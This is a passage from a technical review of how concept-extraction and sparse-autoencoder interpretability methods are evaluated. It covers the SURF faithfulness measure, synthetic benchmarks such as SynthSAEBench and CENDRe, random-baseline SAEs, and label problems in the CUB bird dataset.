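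Fidelity on CUB also depends heavily on accuracy, because two classifiers that are usually right will usually agree, even if they rely on different features. The CBM was a separate model that was not built to imitate the original network, yet it agreed with that network on 77.5 per cent of images. This was slightly more than the model that Kazhdan and colleagues had extracted from the network.

The true attribute labels predicted the species with 96.4 per cent accuracy, but this does not help much, because class-level labels nearly identify the species. The test can therefore show that the labelled attributes do not explain a network's behaviour, but not whether the network, the labels or the method of reading them is responsible.

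### SURF

Kazhdan and colleagues let a second model learn how to get from concepts to predictions, and a flexible model can make up for bad concepts. Kumar and Ahuja remove that freedom in their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF). A surrogate, in their terms, is whatever turns an explanation back into the model's output. Theirs has nothing to learn. For class i, it multiplies each concept score by the importance that the explanation gives that concept and adds up the results:

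ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ sᵢₖ

Here sᵢₖ is the image's score on the k-th concept for class i, and αᵢₖ is that concept's importance. The formula is modelled on the network's last layer, which computes the score for class i as h · fᵢ plus a constant, where h is the image's embedding and fᵢ is the weight vector for the class. Dividing fᵢ by its length gives a concept vector, and the length is the concept's importance.

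SURF compares ŷ with the true class scores y in two ways. The first averages the absolute difference over all images and classes. The second converts both sets of scores into probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences between them, which ranges from 0 (a perfect match) to 1.

In the four-object example, suppose a network gives a red sphere a score of 2 for "sphere" and −2 for "cube", which correspond to probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. An explanation has the right two concept vectors but gives each half the importance it should have, so its scores are 1 and −1 and its probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The predicted class is the same, but the average score error is 1 and the probability error is 0.10.

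Kumar and Ahuja tested the measure itself with explanations whose quality they knew in advance. They used a ResNet-50 trained to recognise objects in the Caltech-101 photographs. The perfect explanation consisted of the weights of the network's last layer. To make worse explanations, they first replaced the importances with random numbers, then the concept vectors as well. The table gives the probability error under SURF and two older measures, from the extraction methods ICE and ConceptSHAP.

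| Explanation | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.000 |
| Correct vectors, random importances | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.862 |
| Random vectors and importances | 0.882 | 0.125 | 0.883 |

ICE's measure rebuilds the embedding from the concepts and passes it through the original last layer. It doesn't use the importances, so it can't detect that they are wrong. ConceptSHAP's measure trains a small network with about a million weights to map the concepts to the embedding, and it gives the random explanation a much better score than the perfect one. This probably happens for the same reason that a CBM can reach high accuracy with random concepts.

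SURF puts the three explanations in the right order, but correct vectors with random importances score 0.862, almost as badly as a fully random explanation. A poor SURF score therefore doesn't show that an extractor found the wrong concepts, because it may have found the right ones and assigned them the wrong importances.

### Results for seven extractors

Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven extractors on the same network, each with five concepts per class. ICE and CRAFT use matrix factorisation. CDISCO uses singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA, and ConceptSHAP looks for concepts that are sufficient to keep the model accurate. In MCD and HU-MCD, a concept is a subspace instead of a single direction. The last row repeats the fully random explanation from the check above.

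| Method | Score error | Probability error | Same top class as network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2 |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7 |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4 |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9 |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6 |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3 |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2 |
| Random explanation | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3 |

The SAE did best by a wide margin, and three methods had errors about as large as the random explanation's. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful to the network. They suggest this is partly because most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class. When SURF applies the concepts for "piano" to a photograph of a crab, nothing in the extraction ensures that the resulting values are meaningful.

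CRAFT's explanation agreed with the network on the top class for 90.6 per cent of images, yet its probability error was no better than random. This would happen if its scores put the network's top class first but were all far too small, because nearly equal scores give nearly equal probabilities. CRAFT measures importance by how much a concept contributes to the variation in the output, and this measure isn't designed to be a multiplier in a sum. Rescaling the importances before the comparison would show how much of the error comes from the choice of units. Rescaling probably wouldn't remove all of the error, because CRAFT's ranking of the full list of classes had a correlation of only 0.07 with the network's, compared with 0.37 for the SAE.

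The ranking of the methods also changed with the task. On a network that predicts attributes of faces, such as whether a person is smiling, MCD reproduced 96.6 per cent of the predictions and the SAE 81.9 per cent. On a network that estimates age, the SAE's explanation differed from the network's estimate by 3.7 years on average and CDISCO's by 32.6. SURF sets no pass mark, so whether a difference of 3.7 years counts as unfaithful depends on what the explanation is for.

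Using more concepts didn't reliably help. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off, the SAE improved and then fluctuated, and the other four gained little or got worse. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both had few concepts. A deletion test in earlier work had ranked HU-MCD higher outright, so the ranking can depend on whether the test uses deletion or a surrogate.

SURF applies only to the last layer, because concepts in earlier layers affect the output through further nonlinear steps. Even in the last layer, a perfect score may be of little use. The check used the last layer itself as the perfect explanation. For a CUB classifier, that would be 200 vectors, one per species, which would reproduce the predictions exactly without identifying features such as wings or crowns.

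A perfect score also doesn't prove that the model uses the concepts. Suppose the test images show only red cubes and blue spheres, and the network scores "sphere" by shape alone, giving 2 to spheres and −2 to cubes. An explanation that gives the concept "blue" an importance of 2 produces the same numbers on every image, so its SURF error is zero even though the network doesn't use colour.

A single red sphere would reveal the mistake, because the network's score would be 2 and the explanation's −2. Evaluators could therefore apply SURF to edited pairs such as those in synCUB, where attributes appear in unfamiliar combinations. Klotz and colleagues suggest another way to connect concepts with predictions, by switching the matched latents on or off directly and checking whether the predictions of a classifier trained on the attributes change accordingly.

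## Benchmarks in which the model's own features are known

CLEVR's labels describe its images exactly, but they can't show which concepts a network has encoded. Researchers have tried to address this by choosing some concepts and training a network on a task that depends on them, or by skipping the network and generating embeddings directly from vectors they have chosen.

### Training tasks built from chosen concepts

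Kim and colleagues used a task of this kind in the 2018 paper that introduced concept activation vectors. They printed captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and varied how often a caption named the wrong class. A network trained on these images could rely on the picture, the caption or both. To find out which, they tested each network on photographs without captions. If its accuracy fell sharply, it must have been relying on the captions, and they could compare this result with the importance their method gave to the caption.

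Yeh and colleagues, who introduced ConceptSHAP in 2020, drew images with up to 15 simple shapes, only five of which determined the labels. A good extractor should find those five and ignore the rest. This design covers more concepts than the caption experiment, but it assumes that an accurate network represents the five shapes as separate concepts.

*CENDRe* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2026) applies the idea to time series, such as vibration readings from a machine. Each of its artificial datasets has 1,000 series of 400 time steps. The generator starts each series as a slow, noisy wave, then adds a 40-step pattern at a random position, for example a square bump in one class and a triangular bump in the other. In some datasets, only one class contains a shape. Another family of datasets puts the patterns in frequency bands, such as 70–75 Hz for one class and 170–175 Hz for the other.

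A network that separates time series with a square from those without one could learn to detect either the square or its absence. Holzapfel and colleagues therefore treat absence as a separate concept and record the time steps where the pattern is missing. The F1 matching used on CUB would give no credit to a latent that activated only for birds without striped wings.

The extractors in this test mark where in a series each concept occurs. For each pattern, Holzapfel and colleagues take the best-fitting concept and measure what share of its marking falls in the right place. On the task of telling a circular bump from no bump, their own method, CENDRe, averaged 0.73, and an older method, ECLAD-ts, averaged 0.82. A third method, MultiVISION, averaged 0.58, although its markings showed no coherent pattern. Its score is fairly high partly because the absence of a bump also counts as a pattern.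 If a method spreads its marking evenly over a series with one 40-step bump, 10 per cent falls on the bump and 90 per cent on its absence, for an average of 0.5.

The gap between the two better methods is harder to interpret. On squares, ECLAD-ts marked the whole shape, while CENDRe put more weight on the corners. Holzapfel and colleagues think the network may use only part of the shape, in which case CENDRe is more faithful despite its lower score. Testing the network on series that contain only a corner or only a flat top would help to settle this.

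### Why the network may solve the task another way

Holzapfel and colleagues state that they assume their networks rely on the planted patterns. But a network can solve the training task in an unintended way. To separate squares from triangles, for instance, it needs to recognise only one of them, because every series without a square contains a triangle. An extractor that finds no concept for triangles may therefore be right. In the CLEVR task of Bortolotti and colleagues, the models predicted the classes almost perfectly without learning the labelled concepts.

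The risk also limits which datasets are worth building. Holzapfel and colleagues kept their frequency patterns to single-channel series because they expected networks given two channels to pick up local shapes in the signal instead of the frequency bands. In their view, such a benchmark is informative only if the dataset makes the network's behaviour highly predictable, and that condition is hard to meet even with their simpler datasets.

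The problem remains when the classes depend on more concepts. Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, built a synthetic image set in which six logical rules over 16 concepts determine three classes. The rules can require a concept to be present or absent. With embeddings from one pretrained network, a classifier got more than 94 per cent of the classes right, but linear detectors for the concepts averaged only 56.9 per cent. With another version of the same network, the detectors averaged 93.3 per cent.

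The first network's embeddings evidently supported the classification, but most of the concepts were not easy to read from them. Part of this gap could come from the amount of training data, since the classifier had 5,000 images per class and each detector had 1,000 in total. Mirhaji and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not rule out shortcuts based on the image backgrounds.

The caption experiment is still the better example to follow, because it checked the networks' behaviour before grading the explanations. But a behavioural check shows only which information a network uses, not the vectors that represent it.

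### Embeddings generated from known vectors

When a benchmark uses synthetic embeddings, each feature's vector is known because it was used to generate them. The usual method follows the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent far more features than its embeddings have dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, the directions overlap slightly, and only a few features are active for any one input.

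Korznikov and colleagues used a simple version in the experiment mentioned at the start. They drew 3,200 random directions fᵢ, each of length 1, in a space of 100 dimensions, and computed each embedding as

x = Σ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ

Here bᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and 0 if not, and cᵢ is a random positive strength. About 20 features are active at a time. All features are equally common in one dataset, while in the other the most common are active in about 6 per cent of embeddings and the rarest in about three per million. The second distribution is closer to the long tail of rare features that researchers see in practice.

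They then trained four SAE designs on these embeddings, under conditions that should have made the task easy. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, which matched the true figures. For each feature, they found the latent with the most similar direction.

| SAE design | Equally common features | Long tail of rare features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% recovered | 43% recovered |
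| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none recovered | 7–9% recovered |

The three weaker designs still explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the first dataset. BatchTopK did so although only three of its latents had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any true feature. In the second dataset, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, and almost all the features they recovered were among the most common.

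A rough calculation shows how an SAE can rebuild embeddings from the wrong directions. In 100 dimensions, any given direction has a cosine of about 0.35 with the closest of 3,200 random ones. Subtracting a vector's projection onto that closest direction removes 0.35², or about 12 per cent, of its squared length. Repeating this 20 times would leave less than a tenth of the original squared length. A large dictionary of random vectors can therefore rebuild almost anything in so few dimensions, if the search for the closest vectors is good enough. An ordinary SAE would do worse because it selects vectors with only a simple encoder.

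Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit, which leaves fewer ways to rebuild an embedding than the softer limits of the other designs.

They also argue that a more realistic dataset would only be harder, because real features are correlated and theirs are independent. Their results make this less certain, since switching from equally common features to a more realistic long-tailed distribution made the task much harder for TopK but somewhat easier for the other three designs.

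### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* is a larger generator with more structure. Its standard dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 features active at once. The average cosine between a feature's direction and its nearest neighbour's is 0.15. The developers estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google.

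The generator adds two kinds of dependence between features:

- Correlation. For each embedding, the program draws one random number per feature and activates the feature if its number passes a threshold. The numbers are correlated, so some features tend to appear together.
- Hierarchy. About two thirds of the features form 128 trees. A feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of the same parent can be active. If "animal" is active, for example, "dog" or "bird" may be active too, but not both.

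To score the directions an SAE has learned, the benchmark uses the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). With L latents, N features, wⱼ as the vector of latent j and dᵢ as the direction of feature i, all of length 1, the formula is

MCC = (1 / min(L, N)) Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|

The sum covers the pairs chosen by one-to-one Hungarian matching. Despite its name, this version of the coefficient measures the cosine between vectors, while the version in the discussion of matching measures the correlation between concept scores.

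The MCC can be fairly high even when every latent mixes true features. If the true directions for red and sphere are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE learns (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), neither latent represents colour or shape alone, but the MCC is 0.71. Random latents would score roughly 0.15 on the standard dataset because each would have some feature nearby.

The researchers trained five SAE designs with 4,096 latents each. They deliberately used fewer latents than features, because they believe this is always the case for language models. The designs were BatchTopK, Matryoshka, JumpReLU, the older standard SAE, which penalises the sum of its activations, and a matching pursuit SAE, which picks its latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before looking for the next.

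Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, both by MCC and by the F1 between latents and features, although they reconstructed embeddings poorly. Their best F1 was about 0.88. Supervised probes trained on the same embeddings averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the embeddings contained the information needed to detect those features. BatchTopK and JumpReLU ranked in between and performed almost identically. With more active latents, every design detected more of the true activations but also produced more false positives.

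Matching pursuit SAEs, by contrast, had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. The rough calculation above would predict this for a method that searches its dictionary well. Stronger correlations between features had a similar but milder effect, generally improving reconstruction but slightly lowering F1, probably because one latent can cover several features that usually appear together.

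The ranking of designs is not settled. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark, TopK recovered the features best and Matryoshka worst. With 20 active latents, the average best cosine was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. The benchmark's own comparison did not include TopK, used a different recovery score, and trained Matryoshka SAEs with an extra term that revives inactive latents. Any of these differences could affect the ranking, so a claim that one design finds true features best should state the training settings.

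### Random baselines on real language models

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues asked instead whether SAEs with random parts would score worse than fully trained ones. They used embeddings from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and built three handicapped versions of each SAE:

- Frozen decoder. The concept vectors stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
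- Frozen encoder. The encoder's directions stay random, so the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the concept vectors.
- Soft-frozen decoder. The concept vectors can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

These are stricter controls than the untrained SAEs that Klotz and colleagues used on CUB, because part of each SAE still learns. The table gives the results for BatchTopK at one layer of Gemma, averaged over three runs. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the single best latent for a concept, where guessing gives 0.5. The editing test swaps latent values between inputs to change one of the model's answers without changing others. For example, the model's answer for the country Paris is in should change to Japan, while its answer for the language spoken there should remain French.

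| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

A language model also described 200 latents and predicted from each description which texts would activate the latent. The predictions were right 90 per cent of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88 per cent for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, about 30 per cent of the latents still scored above 70 per cent.

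Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. The soft-frozen SAE matches them on editing and the frozen decoder comes closest on probing, but no single baseline does well on everything. Across all the models, layers and designs, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs per SAE, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence of equal scores.

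The editing test also seems to have little power to distinguish better SAEs from worse ones in some settings. In the other Gemma layer and in Llama, fully trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53, and all the frozen ones scored between 0.48 and 0.52.

The soft-frozen SAE is also probably less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its vectors have almost no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with an arbitrary feature. But suppose a latent starts at a random direction r, at right angles to a true feature f. The vector 0.8r + 0.6f still has a cosine of 0.8 with r, so the rule allows it, and it has a cosine of 0.6 with f, which is a very strong resemblance in 2,304 dimensions. The encoder is also unconstrained, so the latent could activate on exactly the right inputs.

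A stricter limit weakens this objection. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, the same latent could reach a cosine of only 0.31 with the feature. Explained variance fell to 0.691, but probing stayed at 0.637 and editing at 0.681. So the scores do depend only loosely on whether the concept vectors align with any feature, even if the main comparison exaggerates how loosely.

Chance matches partly explain the probing results, since each Gemma SAE had 73,728 latents. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design also train all three baselines and report the gap for each metric separately.

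### Which metrics follow true quality

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* takes the question the other way round. It uses SynthSAEBench to build SAEs of known quality, then checks whether popular metrics rank them correctly. The study covers 35 SAEs, with five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and a perfect SAE whose latents are true features. It tests three metrics from SAEBench, a standard suite for language models:

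- Sparse probing trains a classifier on the few latents that best predict a concept.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents that matter most to one class's probe, and checks that this damages that probe more than those for related classes.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe, for example one trained on data in which all doctors are men. It switches off the latents most associated with the unwanted attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears.

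The table shows how closely each metric's ranking of the SAEs agreed with their ranking by MCC, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is a complete reversal. Each metric has a setting for the number of latents involved.

| Metric | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

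The sparse probing figures are for concepts that combine two or three features, at least one of which is too rare to expect the SAE to learn it. Sparse probing tracked true quality fairly well, but distinguished poorly between good SAEs. With 16 latents and concepts that matched a single common feature, nearly every SAE was more than 99 per cent accurate, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

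TPP had no relation to MCC at its usual setting of 10 latents. Its agreement with MCC improved at 500 latents, but it then also agreed with MCC on features the SAEs were not expected to have learned, where there should have been no relation. SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones at 10 latents, although it looks acceptable at that setting otherwise. At larger settings it gave worse SAEs higher scores, possibly because a perfect SAE needs only one latent for the unwanted attribute, so switching off 500 also deletes many unrelated features.

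Results on Gemma-2-2B support the same conclusion. With 500 latents, TPP and SCR scores both fell as SAEs trained, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. The most reliable metric was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, but it distinguished poorly between variants of the same SAE design.

The study counts a metric as valid if it correlates with either MCC or F1, since the two capture different aspects of quality. The two can disagree sharply. TPP with 500 latents had a correlation of 0.60 with MCC and −0.49 with F1, so knowing the true features is not enough to determine which SAE is best. The synthetic test also can't cover the editing test or the scores based on written descriptions, because the artificial features have no meaning in language. These two metrics, which Korznikov and colleagues called into question, therefore still lack a check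 against known features.

### Do sparse sums resemble real networks?

All these results depend on a generator that builds embeddings as sparse sums. The argument for SynthSAEBench is that SAEs rest on the same assumption, so a design that fails when the assumption holds exactly is unlikely to work on a real model. The benchmark also reproduces several findings from language models, including that Matryoshka SAEs learn good features but reconstruct poorly, that matching pursuit SAEs do the opposite, and that supervised probes outperform SAEs.

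This makes the generator more credible, but other kinds of embeddings might produce the same findings. The argument from failure is also incomplete, because a design that fails on the generator's random feature directions could do better on a real network, which may arrange related features in ways that make them easier to separate.

Success on these benchmarks is even harder to generalise to real models. TopK recovered almost every feature in the simplest dataset, but on Gemma its frozen versions stayed competitive with the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the simple dataset. They may be right, but their comparison on Gemma can't show how many true features TopK found there.

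The assumption may be only partly true. SynthSAEBench acknowledges that some features may not be single directions. For instance, a model might place the days of the week around a circle, and an SAE would have to cover the circle with several latents, none of which is the feature itself. Uselis and colleagues found that additive sums explained only about half of the relevant variation in image models.

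Even where sparse sums describe a model's activations well, nobody knows how many features a real model has, how strongly they are correlated or how deep their hierarchies go, so the generator's settings are educated guesses. The developers suggest building generators on rival assumptions and checking which one makes SAEs behave most as they do on real models. The benchmark would then test the assumptions as well as the SAEs.

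## Errors, gaps and correlations in the labels

Tests on photographs rely on labels supplied by people, a weakness that tests on synthetic embeddings avoid. A correct concept loses points when a label is wrong, and an incorrect one can gain points when two attributes nearly always occur together. Saralajew and colleagues measured the effect of both problems on CUB. They studied CBMs rather than unsupervised extractors, so applying their findings to extracted concepts takes further reasoning.

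### How far the two sets of CUB labels agree

CUB's class-level labels match the workers' judgements of individual photographs on about 82 per cent of image–attribute pairs. Saralajew and colleagues tested whether uncertain judgements caused the mismatch by keeping only those that workers had marked as definite. This left about 55 per cent of the pairs, but agreement rose only to 84 per cent.

Besides hidden parts and the effects of the majority vote, they blame mistakes by the workers. One photograph shows only a bird's head, but the worker also labelled its body and tail.

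In about 65 per cent of the disagreements, the worker marked the attribute as present and the vote changed it to absent. Hidden parts should mostly cause the opposite, with the worker marking an attribute as absent and the vote changing it to present. The vote and the workers' mistakes therefore probably explain more of the mismatch than poor visibility does, although agreement was lowest for attributes that are hard to see, such as tail attributes.

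Label errors lower the score of even a perfect concept, and they lower it most for rare attributes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 photographs show a bird with purple underparts. Workers mark 16 of them correctly and also mark 20 of the other 980 by mistake. Their labels are right 97.6 per cent of the time, but a latent that is active on exactly the 20 photographs with purple underparts has an F1 of only 0.57 against those labels.

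Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the annotations limits their matching score. It also limits their test with edited images, which uses the latents matched on the original labels. To check the edits, they trained a standard image network directly on CUB's attribute labels, and its scores suggest how low the limit might be. Its mean F1 across attributes was 0.42 on validation photographs, compared with 0.62 for a similar network on COCO. Small details on birds are hard to see, so label errors may not explain the whole gap. Still, an extractor that never sees the labels is unlikely to score close to 1 on them.

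A wrong label can also lower the score of a correct latent. If a latent for orange is active on a photograph of a plainly orange bird that a worker labelled "not orange", the activation counts as a false positive in F1. It would count the same way if the label were correct and the latent were responding to orange on the wrong part of the bird, so telling the two cases apart requires looking at the photograph.

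### What the attributes reveal about the species

Class-level labels almost identify the species, as the test by Kazhdan and colleagues showed. Saralajew and colleagues ran a similar test with the workers' image-level labels for the same 112 attributes, using a linear classifier, a small neural network and a set of decision trees. The neural network did best, with 37.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 0.5 per cent for guessing. Ignoring the less certain labels didn't improve accuracy, and keeping only the most certain ones made it considerably worse.

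Widely used CBMs identify more than 70 per cent of the birds. If their concept scores contained only what the workers recorded, accuracy should be closer to 37.5 per cent. It could be higher because the workers' labels contain errors and a network can use details that a yes-or-no label omits, such as how curved a bill is, but the large gap still needs explaining.

With class-level labels, a model can also infer a bird's attributes from its species, and real models come fairly close to doing so. Saralajew and colleagues tested a concept embedding model (CEM), a CBM with a vector for each concept. On average, its 112 yes-or-no predictions for a photograph differed from the nearest species' attribute list in only four places. The CEM matched 95 per cent of the class-level labels but only 81 per cent of the workers' labels.

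Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can score well above 82 per cent on class-level labels only by using cues to the species. This is slightly too strong, since a network that judged the bird correctly would agree with the vote wherever the worker had made a mistake. Another CEM, trained on the workers' labels, agreed with 84 per cent of the class-level labels but only 80 per cent of the workers' labels for new photographs. Training may have averaged out some of the workers' errors, but 84 per cent is still far below 95 per cent.

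### How species information reaches the concept scores

A model may use information about the species that its concept scores don't contain, because its prediction bypasses those scores. To check for this, Saralajew and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the species from the scores alone and compared the results with the model's own predictions. They repeated the test after rounding each score to yes or no. All figures in the table are percentages of birds identified correctly.

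| Model | Training labels | Model's own prediction | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | Class-level | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 |
| CEM | Image-level | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 |
| CBM | Class-level | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| CBM | Image-level | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 |

Probes given only the CEM's concept scores predict much less accurately than the CEM itself, especially with image-level labels. Probes on its internal concept vectors recovered nearly all of the difference, reaching 75.0 and 68.6 per cent, so the missing information was in the vectors, which a user who reads the scores never sees. The basic CBM's classifier receives only the scores, so its smaller gaps may simply reflect differences in how the researchers trained the classifier and the probe.

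Rounding somewhat reduced the leakage for the models trained on image-level labels. It changed almost nothing for those trained on class-level labels, because yes-or-no answers alone are enough to identify most species.

The scores themselves can also contain species information. To find out how it gets there, Saralajew and colleagues varied the network's receptive field, the part of the image that can affect a single feature. A feature in a ResNet-50 can draw on most or all of the image, while BagNets, a related family of networks, limit each feature to a small square patch. The researchers trained these networks on class-level attributes only, used the best-matching patch to score each concept, and then trained a probe to predict the species from these scores.

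| Network | Patch size in pixels | Attribute accuracy (%) | Species accuracy from concept scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8 | 72 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 | 90.4 | 43 |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 | 84.0 | 32 |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 | 76.2 | 16 |

The images are 224 by 224 pixels, so even the largest patch covers only about 2 per cent of the area. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet-50's concept scores comes from beyond a local patch. But attribute accuracy also falls as the patches shrink, because a tiny patch can't show the shape of a wing, and that alone would lower species accuracy. The researchers also note that the networks may differ in more than patch size.

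The researchers also trained BagNet-33 on species and attributes together, which raised species accuracy from 43 to 55 per cent but lowered the accuracy of its attribute concepts from 90 to 71 per cent.

The length of the embedding can also carry information about the species. A standard CBM computes the score for concept i as

wᵢ · z = ‖wᵢ‖ ‖z‖ cos θᵢ

where z is the embedding, wᵢ is the concept's weight vector and θᵢ is the angle between them. A longer embedding makes all the positive scores larger at once, whatever its direction. When Saralajew and colleagues fixed the lengths of both vectors in a standard CBM, species accuracy collapsed from 40 to 3 per cent. The cosine scores that Stein and colleagues used ignore length, while SAE activations generally depend on it, so the two kinds of concept score may differ in how much they reveal about the species.

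The researchers say BagNet-33's scores contain roughly as much species information as the annotations, based on its accuracy of 43 per cent with class-level labels and 25 per cent with image-level labels, compared with the reference figure of 37.5 per cent. They don't say how close to 37.5 counts as agreement, so this is only a loose match.

### The head as a stand-in for other parts

A BagNet's concept score comes from a single known patch of the image, so the patch's location is easy to check. Saralajew and colleagues counted a concept as correctly located if the centre of its patch was within about 34 pixels of the keypoint for the right body part. They checked only concepts that were present and the model had predicted correctly. A point placed at random in the image would pass at most about 7 per cent of the time.

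| Body part | Located correctly, class-level training (%) | Located correctly, image-level training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80 | 59 |
| Body | 18 | 46 |
| Wing | 21 | 39 |
| Tail | 1 | 8 |
| Leg | 3 | 4 |

With class-level labels, the network predicted attributes of the body, wings and tail mainly from the head. All photographs of a species have the same labels, so the head, which is a very good guide to the species, is also a good guide to every attribute. Image-level labels reduced this reliance on the head, but the results for tails and legs were still close to chance or below it.

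A stricter test compared attributes that share a description but belong to different parts, such as a yellow belly and a yellow throat. The patch was closer to the correct part in 52 per cent of cases with class-level labels and 57 per cent with image-level labels, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

The researchers then blurred either the body part that a concept refers to, an unrelated part of the bird or a random region, and measured how far the concept's score fell. BagNet-33's scores, which range from −1 to 1, fell by 0.44 for the correct part, about 0.28 for an unrelated part and about 0.08 for a random region. The scores therefore depended on other parts of the bird as well as the correct one. The average fall was 0.76 for parts of the head and 0.14 for parts elsewhere.

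Blurring the correct part lowered the CEM's concept scores, which range from 0 to 1, by 0.034, while blurring an unrelated part lowered them by about 0.031. But blurring the correct part changed the CEM's predicted species in 19 per cent of cases, even though the concept scores barely changed.

Earlier studies had found similar faults in CBMs. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher removed the bill from a photograph of a bird. Their model still confidently predicted the bill's colour, length and shape, and it still predicted two of the three after they removed the whole head. A single photograph proves little, but it shows that a network that sees the whole image can predict features of the bill from the rest of the bird, even without the head.

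*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) tested many more images by covering body parts with black patches. On CUB, covering the relevant part changed a CBM's concept prediction, which ranges from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.113. Covering an irrelevant part changed it by 0.107. The model could apparently infer the colour of a hidden tail from the rest of the bird. On COCO, where the labels describe separate objects, the difference was larger (0.144 against 0.095).

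### From bottleneck models to extracted concepts

An SAE trained on CLIP embeddings isn't trained on CUB's labels, so class-level labels can't make it rely on the head. The problem arises in the scoring, if a latent that represents a kind of bird fits the labels for a wing colour. Such latents are quite likely, because Klotz and colleagues use embeddings that summarise the whole image, and in the CUB audit the concept scores got most of their species information from access to the whole image. Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that species were far easier to predict from an ordinary image network than CUB's attributes were.

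This can mislead an evaluator. Suppose that 15 of 200 equally common species have black wings, and that the wings are visible in 70 per cent of the photographs of those species. The class-level label is "present" for all of these photographs, while the image-level label is "present" only when the wings are visible. One latent is active on every photograph of a bird family that contains 12 of the 15 species. Another is active exactly when black wings are visible.

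| Latent | F1 with class-level labels | F1 with image-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Bird family | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Visible black wings | 0.82 | 1.00 |

With class-level labels, the evaluator would choose the wrong latent. The same latent could also match other attributes. If 10 of the 12 species in the family also have a hooked bill, and no other species does, the latent's F1 for "hooked bill" is 0.91. The extractor would then get credit in the average score for two visual concepts when it had found neither.

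This is a greater concern for the comparison by Rocchi and colleagues, who used class-level labels, than for the one by Klotz and colleagues, who describe CUB's labels as annotations of individual images. But even with image-level labels, the bird-family latent scores 0.75, which would be an excellent result on CUB.

Comparing photographs of a single species would distinguish a latent for bird family from one for visible wings. Within one species, the bird-family latent is active whether or not the wings are visible, so its ROC-AUC is 0.5, while the visible-wings latent scores 1. This check works only with image-level labels, because class-level labels don't vary within a species. It also depends on the workers having reliably recorded which parts they could see.

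### Attributes that occur together

One attribute can serve as a proxy for another even when no species is involved. Heidemann and colleagues found that some of the strongest correlations in CUB were between attributes that give neighbouring parts the same colour, such as a blue forehead and a blue crown. For each pair of attributes, they compared the model's accuracy on test images that have both or neither with its accuracy on images that have only one. The correlation was above 0.6 in 119 of the roughly 5,100 pairs they plotted, and for these pairs the model was clearly less accurate on images with only one attribute.

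Researchers can't vary the correlation in CUB, so Heidemann and colleagues generated new scenes with the CLEVR software. Each scene contained two to four objects drawn from six shapes, including a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). They controlled how often these two appeared together in training, then tested the networks on scenes in which the shapes appeared independently of each other.

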